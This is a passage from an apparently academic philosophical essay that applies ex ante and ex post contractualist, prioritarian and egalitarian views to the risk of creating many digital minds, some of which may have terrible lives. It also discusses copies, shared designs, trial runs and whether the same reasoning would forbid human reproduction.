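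The 2021 view favors creation at every size in the table, mainly because Voorhoeve's formula, which he offers as one possible statement of the view, adds a mind's prospects at full value instead of taking their square root. For a million minds, the verdict turns against creation at *a* = 0.061 if only outcomes count, at about 0.066 on the 2016 view and at about 0.074 on the 2021 view. The good prospects that the minds share therefore help justify the terrible lives, but how much they help depends on a weight that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey chose by thinking about people who will certainly exist, like Gina and Herb in their article. One option gives Gina and Herb an even chance of ending up at 80 and 40 or at 40 and 80, and the other gives Gina slightly less than 80 and Herb slightly more than 40 for certain. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey ask how much the gap must shrink before we should give up the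 equal chances. Someone could answer that confidently without knowing how much a good prospect should count for a mind that need never have existed.

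## Whether a mind not yet created has a prospect or a complaint

On an ex ante view, the creator may make a million minds because each of them has a prospect worth 9.89. But a prospect has to belong to someone, and none of these minds exists before the creator acts. The children in Frick's vaccine case existed before anyone chose a vaccine, so we could ask what each child's chances were. For minds that don't exist yet, "each mind's chances" could mean several things, and the ex ante verdict depends on which meaning we choose.

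The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete until we say how to pick people out, because the same person can have good prospects under one description and bad prospects under another. In the worked example, "mind number 7" has an expected welfare of 9.89, while "the mind that fares worst" has an expected welfare of almost exactly −100, even though they might be the same mind. Creation looks good for every mind if we identify them by number, but terrible for about a thousand of them if we identify them by their final rank.

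Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this difference to distinguish ex ante from ex post views. Ex ante, we consider individuals under labels that pick out the same individual in every outcome, such as a legal name or "person one". Ex post, we use labels such as "the worst off given policy X", which pick out different individuals in different outcomes. This gives defenders of the ex ante view a reason to label people by number rather than by rank, but only for people who exist. If the creator generates each mind from random settings, "mind number 7" means whichever mind she happens to make seventh, so it also picks out different individuals in different outcomes. Only a complete specification of a mind always picks out the same mind, and the creator will almost certainly never run any given specification.

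### Discounting by the chance of existing

Someone who insists on complete specifications has to count the chance that a mind will never exist. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, does this for future people when it compares preventing human extinction with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, assuming ex ante contractualism. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so a couple has roughly 7 × 10^17 possible children. Each is so unlikely to be born that, according to Fischer and his co-author, each has an "infinitesimally weak claim to aid", much weaker than that of a child at risk of malaria.

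Suppose the creator draws her million minds at random from 10^18 possible ones. Each possible mind has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing and a one-in-10^15 chance of a terrible life. Its complaint about that risk has a strength of 10^-13, before we subtract anything for its chance of a good life. An engineer who would lose 0.1 by working on the project has a complaint a trillion times stronger.

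Discounting a possible mind's complaint by its small chance of being created makes the victim's complaint negligible, whatever the minds' odds of a good life. If all million minds were certain to have terrible lives, any given possible mind would still have a complaint of only 10^-10. Suppose somebody alive would lose 0.001 without the project, a ten-thousandth of the value of a good life. An ex ante contractualist who discounts in this way would let the creator make a million miserable minds to spare him that loss. The creator could weaken the complaints further by drawing from a larger pool, which would make no difference to what any mind goes through. The same reasoning would excuse pollution certain to sicken everyone born a century from now, since no particular possible person is likely to be born.

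A worse fate would not restore the complaint. Rethink Priorities grants that a tiny risk of decades of torture may give someone a stronger claim than a much larger risk of death, but adds that contractualists may have reason to ignore sufficiently small risks. A chance of one in 10^15 is surely small enough.

Digital minds also make the discount arbitrary. Nobody can specify a particular child before conception, but a creator can write down a million exact specifications and run them all. Each mind on the list is then certain to exist if the project goes ahead, and its complaint about the risk has a strength of 0.1 instead of 10^-13. The complaint would be a trillion times stronger if the creator drew up her list before deciding to go ahead than if she did so afterward.

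Curran also concludes that people in the far future have weak claims on us, but she does not discount for the chance that they will never exist. In her example, a philanthropist can either treat ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe for 100 million people. Halving the risk would save 50 lives on average, but it would improve each person's prospects so little that none of them has a claim comparable to a dying patient's. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive now, and it holds the population size fixed. Her argument would not help a creator of digital minds, because the philanthropist can only slightly reduce a risk that people already face, whereas the minds face no risk unless the creator makes them.

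### Assuming that the mind will exist

We could instead ask what lives a mind might have if it comes to exist, as Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey do with their conditional prospects. Finneron-Burns (2016) gives contractualists a reason to do this, arguing in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* that we owe justification to future people but not to merely possible people. If so, minds that will never exist have no claim, and a mind that will exist keeps its full claim, however unlikely its existence once was.

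Conditional on being created, each mind in the worked example has a prospect of 9.89 and no complaint. If every mind were certain to be miserable, each would have a complaint of 100, so using conditional prospects avoids the worst result of discounting.

But a conditional prospect may describe a gamble that the mind never faced. If things go wrong after a mind starts running, perhaps because its users mistreat it, that mind could have had a good life. Suppose instead that one in every thousand possible designs produces a mind that is miserable whatever happens to it. A creator who can't tell which designs these are still expects 9.89 from any of them. If she makes one of these miserable minds, she had a 99.9% chance of making a different, happier mind, but the mind she made never had any chance of a good life. She can tell it that she didn't know how it would turn out, but not that she took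 a good bet on its behalf.

Frick would accept ignorance of which designs were bad as an excuse if finding out would have been too burdensome. Steuwer would not, because he discounts complaints for objective risk but not for ignorance.

With computers, it can be hard to say whether a mind's fate was settled in advance or left to chance. Many programs get their random numbers from a formula that always gives the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called a seed. Suppose a run of bad luck from such a formula ruins a mind's life. If the creator chose the seeds before the mind existed, its fate was already settled, and Steuwer should give its complaint full strength. If the luck came from a device that measures quantum noise, nothing settled the mind's fate in advance, and he should discount the complaint, even though the two minds could have exactly the same miserable life. On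 his view, a creator could weaken her victims' complaints by buying a different random number generator, which suggests that the distinction matters less than he thinks.

### Claims that belong to a type

Another approach gives the claim to a type of individual, which we can describe before anyone fits the description. Contractualists developed it in response to Parfit's non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a community chooses between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed if the community had chosen conservation. These later people still have lives worth living, so depletion has made none of them worse off than they would have been, and it is hard to see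 what they can complain about.

Scanlon has suggested that the objection belongs to a position and not to the individual who occupies it. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, examines this suggestion and Kumar's more detailed version of it. Kumar points out that we can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who the employee is. He thinks a future person could likewise reasonably object to depletion, and that anyone later born into the depleted world is wronged because she is a person of that type.

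Types seem to supply the individual missing from the creator's choice. The type "a mind this company makes" has a prospect of 9.89, and since Kumar judges risks ex ante, it has no complaint. But "a mind with a terrible life" is also a type, and it has a complaint of 100. So we still need a reason to use one description rather than the other.

Martin thinks a description has to be narrow enough that the reasons we attach to it are also the reasons of the person who fits it. Otherwise contractualism tells us what we owe to types rather than to people. She imagines a choice between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but costs more, and no patient who can use one can use the other. If we fund B, someone who receives it can't complain on her own behalf that patients would have done better under A, because she would have had no treatment.

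Martin accepts the broader description when we don't know which treatment a patient could use, because a real person might, for all we know, be in either group. Nobody is in that position when a community chooses depletion, because nobody could exist in both the depleted world and the conserved one. By this test, "a mind this company makes" fairly describes a mind whose luck is decided while it runs, but it is a doubtful description of one whose misery is built into its design, because a happier mind would have been a different mind.

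Katz (2018), in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*, also denies that general principles can give a particular person a complaint in such cases. He thinks they show only that the act is impersonally wrong. Impersonal wrongness could be enough to condemn a careless project, but it would not give any mind a veto.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) distinguishes standpoints that we know belong to actual persons from standpoints that may belong to nobody, and argues that only actual persons can supply the reasons contractualism needs. If we apply this to future minds, some mind is practically certain to occupy the standpoint of a mind with a terrible life when the creator makes a million minds, but the chance is only 9.5% when she makes a hundred. That would favor the description "a mind with a terrible life"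 in large projects. It would also raise the difficulty that Rüger found in Reibetanz's rule, that a tiny doubt about whether anyone will be harmed could greatly weaken the complaint.

| How we pick out the mind | Complaint about the risk alone | Prospect on balance | Complaint if every mind were certain to be miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact specification out of 10^18 | 10^-13 | about +10^-11 | 10^-10 |
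| A mind, assuming that it exists | 0.1 | +9.89 | 100 |
| The type "a mind this company makes" | 0.1 | +9.89 | 100 |
| The type "a mind with a terrible life" | 100 | −100 | 100 |

### Lives that are worse than nothing

The non-identity problem may also seem to defeat the worst-off mind's complaint on an ex post view. If the creator had decided differently, that mind would not have existed, so it would not have had a better life.

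Broome, whose argument Rüger largely accepts, holds that it can't be better for someone to live than never to have lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. The same reasoning rules out saying that never living would have been better for a miserable mind, which is the victim's complaint in the ex post contractualist's argument against creation.

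The people in Parfit's depleted world have nothing to complain about because their lives are worth living and could not have gone better. A mind at −100, where zero is a life neither good nor bad overall, can complain about the life itself. Rüger therefore allows someone to complain either if she would have been better off under another option, or if her life is bad overall and another option would not have given her such a life. The miserable mind can point to an outcome in which it would not be suffering, without claiming that this outcome would have been better for it. The strength of its complaint presumably depends on how far its life falls below zero, so that strength can still be 100.

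Otsuka has proposed that complaints should count for much less when they come from people whose existence depends on our choice, as it does for all of the million minds. But Otsuka's reason is that someone with a mediocre life has already gained something by existing, which weakens her claim to a further benefit. That reason doesn't apply to a mind at −100, which has gained nothing. Rüger rejects the distinction and holds that people's complaints are equally strong whether or not their existence depends on our choice.

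Broome's argument also helps ex post contractualists answer the objection that they violate Weak Ex Ante Pareto when they forbid the creator to make 1,000 minds that a patient needs. If a mind that never exists has no welfare level, creating it does not raise its expected welfare, so only the patient's expected welfare would be higher.

### Why a happy mind can't complain of being left out

Most people think that if a child would have a miserable life, that is a reason not to have the child, but far fewer think that if the child would have a happy life, that is in itself a reason to have it. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the *procreation asymmetry*.

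Contractualists can explain the asymmetry between creating miserable minds and creating happy ones by asking who would be there to complain. A miserable mind can object to having been made, but if the creator decides against making a happy one, nobody has missed out on anything. If this is right, the ex post contractualist's limit when nobody alive needs the minds is zero, not 105.

This explanation may not work. When we refuse to create a miserable mind, we do so because its life would be bad for it, even though it does not exist yet. It is unclear why the good life a happy mind would have should not move us in the same way. Jeff McMahan, whose view Rüger discusses, thinks that creating someone with a good life can benefit her even if it does not make her better off than she would have been. He suggests that such benefits may count for less than benefits to people who will exist anyway.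 A contractualist can agree that existing is good for the happy mind and still say that leaving it uncreated wrongs nobody. But then the asymmetry is only about complaints, and the good life might still give the creator another kind of reason to make the mind.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz would count happy minds only if they come to exist. On their view, existing can be better for a happy mind than not existing, but never being created isn't worse for it. Rüger objects that the value of creating the minds would then depend on whether the creator makes them, so the creator could not use that value to decide without already knowing the decision.

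The ex post contractualist's complaints don't have this problem. The creator can ask in advance what complaints there would be if she made the minds and if she didn't, and the answers don't depend on what she chooses.

### Good lives that count without a complaint

Rüger judges a choice by people's complaints and by its overall value, which he measures from no particular person's point of view. He argues that good lives add to that value even though nobody has a complaint if those lives are never created.

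To show that adding a happy person makes an outcome better, he compares three outcomes. In the first, one person has a welfare of 9. In the second, that person has 10 and a new person has 7. This seems better, because the original person has gained and the newcomer has a good life. In the third, the original person is back at 9 and the newcomer has 10. This seems better again, because the total and the average are higher and the gap between the two is smaller. So the third outcome is better than the first, and the only difference between them is the newcomer's good life. To resist the conclusion, we would have to reject one of the comparisons or deny that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

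Rüger also thinks that if there is a reason to do something and no reason against it, we ought to do it. So if someone could press a button that created happy people in a distant galaxy, without affecting anybody else, she would have to press it. A creator with computers to spare and a design that guaranteed good lives would likewise have to use them. Rüger accepts such obligations in principle, although he is unsure whether his argument works for having children.

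Rüger keeps a *weak asymmetry*. If a life would be miserable, that counts twice against creating it, because it would lower the overall value and because the person would have a complaint. If a life would be good, that counts only once in favor. Suppose someone can create either two people, one with a welfare of 10 and one with −9, or nobody. Creating the two people would give a total of +1, but Rüger expects many people to think they should not be created, and the second person's complaint explains why.

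He does not say how much overall value it takes to outweigh a complaint, and his chapter on creation leaves out risk. To apply his view to the worked example, we can calculate overall value by adding up expected welfare, as he does for simplicity, and measure complaints by his expected-strongest-complaint rule. The last column shows how many units of overall value each unit of complaint must outweigh to stop the project.

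| Minds created | Expected overall value | Expected strongest complaint | Weight a complaint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.89 | 0.1 | 98.9 |
| 1,000 | 9,890 | 63.2 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 98,900 | about 100 | 989 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,890,000 | about 100 | 98,900 |

In Rüger's two-person case, a complaint of 9 only has to outweigh one unit of value, so a weight just above 0.11 is enough. To stop a project of a million minds, the weight would have to be almost a million times higher. If overall value counts, larger projects are easier to justify, because their value keeps growing while the strongest complaint can't exceed 100. If every victim's complaint counted, not only the strongest, the required weight would stay at 98.9 whatever the number of minds.

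Rüger concedes that complaints might make little difference in practice. So many people could live in the future that overall value may almost entirely determine what a theory recommends, even if the theory gives it only a small role. Someone who wants to keep the veto would have to hold that no amount of value can outweigh a complaint about a terrible life. Rüger rejects this because he thinks there must be a limit to the value we should give up to satisfy complaints.

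On Rüger's view, some minds with good lives also have grounds for complaint. If the creator could have given the same mind a welfare of 20 instead of 10, perhaps by running it longer, that mind has a complaint of 10. She could avoid the complaint by not creating the mind, or by creating a different one whose life could not have been improved. It seems perverse not to create a happy mind because it could have been happier. Rüger thinks we may sometimes accept this result, and that at other times the complaint is not justified because satisfying it would burden someone else more. The problem could be common for digital minds, since a creator with more computing power could almost always have done a little more for the minds she made.

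### Copies

Comparing individuals' complaints requires knowing how many individuals there are, and the worked example counts each mind as a separate individual. Suppose the creator makes all million minds by copying one file, and their lives then go differently. If each copy is a separate individual, about a thousand of them have a complaint of 100. If the copies are all one person living many lives, that person has a total welfare of about 9,890,000. Contractualists let a person's gains make up for her own losses, so she would have no complaint and there would be no veto.

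That answer is hard to believe, because a copy in misery gets nothing from the good lives of the others. It has no memory of them and no prospect of sharing them. Benefits can make up for a burden within one life partly because the person who bears the burden also enjoys the benefits. If this is what matters, we should count complaints by separate streams of experience, even if the copies are one person in some other sense.

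Exact duplicates make the count even harder. Suppose a thousand copies live exactly the same terrible life, and each life grounds a complaint of strength 100. If the copies are a thousand individuals, the strongest complaint is 100. It is also 100 if repeating an experience exactly adds nothing. But if the copies are one person who suffers the same life a thousand times, that person's complaint is 100,000. Now suppose a patient would lose 100 without the project. Her complaint would match one of 100, so the creator could go ahead for her sake, but it would not match one of 100,000.

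## Whether it matters that the minds share one fate or are created one at a time

In the worked example, at least one terrible life is nearly certain because the risks to the million minds are independent. The risks to minds built on one design may be correlated. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that developers could mass-produce copies of advanced AI systems soon after creating them, because running the systems takes far less computing power than developing them. If a mistake in development made the original system miserable, every copy might be miserable too.

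Now suppose that all million minds run on one design. There is a 0.1% chance that the design makes them all miserable, at a welfare of −100, and a 99.9% chance that it gives them all good lives, at +10. Each mind's expected welfare is still 9.89, and the expected number of terrible lives is still 1,000. But the chance that any mind has a terrible life is only 0.1%, so the expected strongest complaint falls from nearly 100 to 0.1.

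The creator could also spread the minds over several designs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a flaw:

| Separate designs | Minds on each | Expected terrible lives | Expected strongest complaint | Ex post prioritarian total (*a* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | +246,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | +246,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | +246,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | +246,000 |
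| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | nearly 100 | +246,000 |

Ex post prioritarians are indifferent between the rows, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts vary together. Ex ante theorists are indifferent too, since each mind's prospect is the same in every row. A strict ex post contractualist, who cares only about the strongest complaint, much prefers a single design. For her, the limits on the number of minds become limits on the number of designs. If an existing person would lose 10 without the minds, the creator may use at most 105 independent designs but may run any number of copies of each. An insurer would instead advise the creator never to put every mind on the same design.

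### Why a strict ex post contractualist prefers a shared fate

Rüger illustrates the reason with two existing people, Ann and Bob, who each face a 50% risk of death. In one version, the risks are linked so that exactly one person will die. In the other, the risks are independent, so there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Ann and Bob each have the same complaint in both versions, so an ex ante contractualist is indifferent between them. Otsuka would also be indifferent, because he counts expected deaths and there is one in each version.

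Rüger grants that indifference is intuitive but chooses the independent risks, because they lower the chance that somebody dies from 100% to 75%. The chance that both die doesn't outweigh this benefit, since on a view that doesn't add up complaints, a second death doesn't make the strongest complaint any stronger. By the same reasoning, a single coin toss that killed both or neither would be better still, with only a 50% chance that anybody dies. The shared design works the same way, with a million people instead of two.

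The legal philosopher Victor Tadros has tried to give this preference a deeper basis. He thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations in which harm is certain, because two deaths are separate losses to separate people, not one double loss. Steuwer replies that the second victim matters as much as the first.

Steuwer develops the point with two more ways of stopping the comet that threatens America. One uses automatic guns, each with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing a different Californian, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. The other releases a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all forty million Californians, similar to the one-in-a-million risk to a million people that Rüger used to test Otsuka's method. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Rüger's rule treats the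 risk from the gas as trivial, so it implies that the government should release the gas to save Bob Johnson's leg. Ex post contractualists usually accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting victims whom nobody can name. Steuwer thinks the gas case shows that ex post contractualists sometimes neglect such victims too.

Preferring a shared fate may not always be a mistake. One factory might leak a little poison every day and be almost certain to kill some of its neighbours over the years, while another might explode but probably never will. Someone could reasonably prefer a town with the second factory even if the expected number of deaths were the same. The preference would be easy to accept if it only broke ties between equally harmful projects.

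But under the strict rule, whether the minds share one fate can matter much more. Suppose a patient will lose 60 without the minds, and the shared design has a 50% chance of making all million miserable. The expected strongest complaint is 50, so the creator may go ahead for the patient's sake. If the minds instead faced independent 0.1% risks of misery, the expected strongest complaint would be nearly 100, and she would have to refuse. The strict rule therefore permits a project with an expected 500,000 terrible lives and an expected welfare of −45 for each mind, but forbids one with an expected 1,000 terrible lives and an expected welfare of 9.89 for each mind. This seems to me a decisive objection to the strict rule, though not to measuring complaints ex post. Rüger's broader view, which also counts overall value, can avoid the result because the 50% gamble has an expected total of −45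 million.

Some contractualists let complaints add up when they are close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side. That also deals with the 50% gamble, since a million complaints of 50 can together outweigh one of 60. It helps less with the original shared design, where each mind's complaint is only 0.1. One could reply that a small risk of something terrible is never trivial in the way a small annoyance is. Steuwer answers that an ex ante contractualist could then say the same about independent risks, and so could take them seriously without becoming an ex post contractualist. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to a large number of people, contrary to the most popular versions of the ex ante and ex post views. If that is right, a 0.1% chance of a million terrible lives could count for much more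 than 0.1.

Egalitarians also prefer the shared fate, but because it leaves no mind worse off than any other. With independent risks, about a thousand minds end up 110 units below the rest. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey say that it is appropriate to follow each person's expected interests when everyone in a gamble will end up equally well off and we consider those people in isolation. An egalitarian who looks only at the minds can therefore treat a million minds that share a fate as she would treat one. On the 2016 mixture of prospects and outcomes, extended to creation as before with *a* = 0.07, each mind is worth +13.0 if they all share a fate and −3.5 if the risks are independent. Unlike the strict contractualist, an egalitarian has no reason to accept the 50% gamble, because equality does not improve a prospect of −45.

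Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also describe a view on which inequality isn't bad in itself but affects how strong people's competing claims are. On that view, too, a shared fate makes the choice easier, because creation is either good for all the minds or bad for all of them, and no mind's good life depends on another's misery. People already alive complicate both views, because a million minds at −100 would be far worse off than nearly everybody else, however equal they were among themselves.

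### Fates that are settled but unknown

Minds can share a fate that nobody could have predicted, for example if the company running them goes bankrupt and a new owner mistreats them all, or one that was fixed in the design before the first mind ran. Steuwer thinks this difference matters a great deal, because his view, objective ex ante contractualism, discounts a complaint when the harm was really a matter of chance, but not when we just didn't know whether it would happen.

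He defends this by distinguishing luckless victims from doomed ones. Broome observed that someone who misses out on a scarce good has a stronger complaint if she never had a chance of getting it. Steuwer thinks the same holds for harms. He illustrates this with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though the writer who published the story could not vouch for it. Each pilot had a 75% risk of dying on his missions. Under a proposed plan, half the planes would carry extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have to fly. Choosing the pilots by lot would have cut each pilot's risk to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer adds a version in which all the pilots take off and none knows whether he is in a doomed plane. He thinks this is no better, even though each pilot would prefer those odds.

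On this view, a mind ruined by bad luck while it is running is luckless, and a mind with a flawed design is doomed. But in the comet case with the genetic predisposition, everybody knows that a Californian is doomed, but not which one. With a single untested design, the creator doesn't know whether any mind is doomed, and Steuwer's cases don't cover that situation.

If the creator gave the complaint its full strength of 100 because the design might be flawed, she would be returning to the naive approach, which treats any possible harm as certain. Steuwer has good reason to avoid this, because he wants contractualism to guide people who must act on their evidence. The natural extension of his view is to discount the complaint by the creator's doubt about whether there are any victims, but not by her doubt about which minds they are. For a single design, this gives 0.1% of 100, or 0.1. The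 complaint is still discounted, but the discount now reflects the creator's evidence rather than a chance the mind had.

The answer changes if there are a million separate designs, one in a thousand of which is flawed. The creator can then be practically certain that some mind is doomed, so the complaint is nearly 100, as it is for an ex post contractualist.

| Source of the 0.1% risk | Ex ante, discounting ignorance | Ex ante, discounting only real chance | Strict ex post |
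|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bad luck while running | none on balance | none on balance | nearly 100 |
| Shared bad luck while running | none on balance | none on balance | 0.1 |
| Flaws in a million separate designs | none on balance | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| A possible flaw in one shared design | none on balance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last entry under real chance could be disputed. Given all the facts, every mind would agree to its creation if the design is sound and refuse if it is flawed. Since the minds' interests don't conflict, the creator might decide as if for a single mind and let the 99.9% chance of a good life outweigh the risk of a bad one. But Steuwer gives no weight to consent that people would give only because they lacked information, and a doomed mind would consent only for that reason.

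Steuwer argues that a world can be deterministic at the level of particles and still leave real chances at the level at which people choose and act. An ordinary coin flip really has a 50% chance of landing heads, because nobody can choose to flip the coin with exactly the force that makes it do so. A lottery won by whoever has the earliest birthday involves only ignorance about who will win. On this view, a digital mind could be merely unlucky even if the computer running it is deterministic, though a fixed random seed is more like the birthday lottery than the coin flip.

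### One decision or a million

Suppose each mind would spare a different living person a loss of 0.2, and the risks are again independent. Creating one mind carries an expected strongest complaint of 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so a strict ex post contractualist may create it. If she decides on a batch, she may create only two. A third would raise the expected strongest complaint to about 0.3, and she can't add the losses of 0.2 together because they fall on different people. If she decides on each mind separately, she may create a million, because each decision again weighs 0.1 against 0.2.

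Steuwer finds the same problem in public policy. In one example, polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless officials release a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is slightly over 1%, which may be low enough to justify releasing the chemical. Across the state, the chance is 63%. An ex post contractualist could therefore allow every county to release the chemical but forbid the state government to do so, although each resident would face the same risk and gain the same benefit. Steuwer asks whom the state would wrong if no county wrongs anybody.

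Horton generalizes the objection. If a moral view implies that an act is wrong, he says, it should imply the same of any series of acts that is equivalent in all morally relevant respects. In his test case, as Rüger presents it, a villain holds a billion children captive. For each child in turn, we choose between letting him cut off the child's hand and giving the child one of a billion lottery tickets. At the end he draws one ticket and kills any child who holds it. If there were only one child, an ex post contractualist would accept the one-in-a-billion risk. If she had to choose for all billion at once, she would let them lose their hands, because otherwise one child would certainly die.

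Rüger replies that there is no inconsistency. On this view, we should treat all the children alike, so we already know that giving out tickets means one child will die, and we should choose the hands each time. This means judging each choice by the series it belongs to, which is reasonable when one person makes every choice and a single draw settles the result. It is harder to do when thousands of companies create minds over many years and none controls the others.

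Even a single creator needs to know which minds belong to the series. If she considers only the next mind, its expected strongest complaint is always 0.1, so she never has a reason to stop. If she counts every mind she has made, she faces the earlier problem that later victims add almost nothing to the strongest complaint, and nothing at all once she knows that one of her minds has had a terrible life. Neither method gives a sensible account of when to stop.

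Contractualists have a reason to assess principles rather than individual acts, because Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an act. If enough people followed a principle allowing anyone to create a mind at these odds to spare somebody a loss of 0.2, the result would almost certainly include a terrible life. The victim's complaint of 100 then counts against the principle whether one creator makes the minds or a million do, so the answer is the same for the county and the state.

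Judging principles also lets benefits accumulate within a life, as in the defence of driving. If each of 500 minds would spare the same living person a loss of 0.2, she would lose 100 under a principle that forbade creating them, and her complaint would be as strong as the victim's. The drawback is that a careful person who wants to make one mind and then stop may have to refrain because of what others would do under the same permission. She could propose a principle with a limit, but a limit of two minds per creator achieves little if there are a million creators.

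Wu argues in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the conflict between judging choices singly and judging them as a sequence also arises without risk, for people who allow only some complaints to add up. Wu thinks they can reject the principles about choice over time that produce the conflict. An ex post contractualist who made a similar move could permit each creation and still condemn the policy. That would answer the charge of inconsistency, but it would leave nobody responsible for preventing about a thousand terrible lives. Prioritarians don't face this problem, because on their view a million acts are exactly a million times as good or bad as one.

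### Trying a few minds first

A creator who proceeds one mind at a time can learn from the results. How much this helps depends on where the risk comes from. If all million minds would share a design, one trial mind can reveal whether the design is flawed. The creator stops if the trial mind is miserable and makes the other 999,999 if it isn't. The expected number of terrible lives falls from 1,000 to 0.001. For an ex post prioritarian with *a* = 0.07, the trial raises the project's value from about −593,000 to about +503,000.

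The trial makes no difference to a strict ex post contractualist. There is still a 0.1% chance that somebody has a terrible life, so the expected strongest complaint is still 0.1. An ex ante contractualist sees some benefit, since the trial raises each later mind's expected welfare by about 0.1 if non-existence counts as 0. But, as with the safety check, an engineer who would lose 0.2 by running the trial has a stronger complaint than any later mind, so the creator may skip it. Only a view that adds up the minds' interests clearly requires her to run it.

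If the risks are independent and the creator already knows that they are 0.1%, she learns nothing about the next mind from a trial. If she doesn't know how large they are, she can estimate them only by making many minds. If 3,000 trial minds all have good lives, she can be fairly confident that the risk is below 0.1%, because a risk of 0.1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. To rule out a one-in-a-million risk with the same confidence, she would need about three million trial minds, which is more than she planned to make.

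All of this assumes that she can tell how a trial mind is faring. Suppose a miserable mind shows no sign of its misery 10% of the time. Running one trial mind then still leaves an expected 100 or so terrible lives on a shared design. Running three would reduce that to about one, provided the signs fail independently. But if the design itself prevents its minds from showing distress, a hundred trial minds would reveal no more than a single trial mind would.

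Bradley and Saad imagine a case in which observation is hardest at the start. A company builds Emma, an emulation of a human brain, by averaging scans from thousands of volunteers and adjusting the result by trial and error. At first her processing is so disordered that nobody can be sure she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years before she can think coherently. They offer the case as an illustration of possible wrongs, not a forecast.

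In a case like Emma's, the prototypes might face a far greater risk than the finished minds. If a company needed ten prototypes, each with an independent 5% risk of a terrible life, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had such a life. The expected strongest complaint would already be 40 before the company had made any of the minds it meant to sell.

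## Whether the veto would also forbid having children

About 130 million babies are born each year, by United Nations estimates. Some of them will have terrible lives, for example because they inherit a disease that causes months of pain and then death. If each child faced the 0.1% risk from the worked example, about 130,000 of a year's babies would have terrible lives. At a risk of one in a million, about 130 would, and the chance that none would is less than 10^-56. Each child's risk would have to fall to about one in 190 million for the chance of at least one terrible life among a year's births to be one half.

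An ex post contractualist who forbids creating a million digital minds, because at least one of them will almost certainly be miserable, therefore seems committed to forbidding human reproduction too. Most people would take this as a sign that her argument contains a mistake. Other views avoid this conclusion more easily. Ex ante contractualists have no objection to having children with good prospects. With *a* = 0.05 and the welfare levels of the worked example, an ex post prioritarian would approve of having children as long as fewer than about one child in 376 had a terrible life.

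### One couple's choice and everybody's

The strict ex post rule does not forbid a particular couple from having a child. If the child has a 0.1% risk of a life at −100, the expected strongest complaint against having it is 0.1. If staying childless would lower one partner's welfare by 5, which is a stronger complaint, the couple may have the child, and the same holds for any risk up to 5%. Only a couple who did not mind either way would have to refrain no matter how small the risk was.

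The answer changes if we judge the general permission to have children instead of one couple's decision. Somebody born under that permission will almost certainly have a complaint of nearly 100. The strongest complaint against withdrawing it might come from a person who longs for children and would never have any. Her loss could be severe, but many childless people live well, so it would rarely be as large as the complaint of the person born. Steuwer's case of polluted groundwater raises the same difficulty, because an ex post contractualist could let each county release a chemical but forbid the state to release it. If she judges principles instead of single acts, as contractualists usually do, she would forbid every couple to have children.

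Would-be parents would lose if everyone stopped having children, but so would others. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to feed or nurse them, and some would die in misery that a younger person could have prevented. The strict rule would let births continue if even one existing person stood to lose 100. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, makes a similar allowance from a very different starting point. He argues that if human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes, we have a collective duty to end procreation, provided that ending it does not cause more of the same evil.

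This defence of having children works only if people would suffer without them. It would fail if machines could look after the last generation well enough, yet few people think the permissibility of having a baby depends on how good such machines are. The defence also applies to creating digital minds, since a patient who would lose 100 without them has the same kind of complaint as the neglected old person.

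### Philosophers who accept the conclusion

*Antinatalists* believe that having children is wrong, so a verdict against human reproduction is not a problem for their view. But their main arguments do not start from the near-certainty that someone in a large group will be miserable.

In 1999, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that parents impose serious burdens on their children without consent. Her argument treats harming someone to save them from something worse differently from harming them to give them a benefit. Vance illustrates this in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*. It is not wrong to break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of a river, but it is wrong to break poor children's arms by dropping gold bars to them from a helicopter, even if the gold is worth far more to them than an unbroken arm. On Shiffrin's view, a good life is like the gold, because nobody suffers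 by not existing. She also denies that a child must exist beforehand for an act to violate its rights. Someone who hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to go off in seven years, will violate the rights of children who have not yet been conceived.

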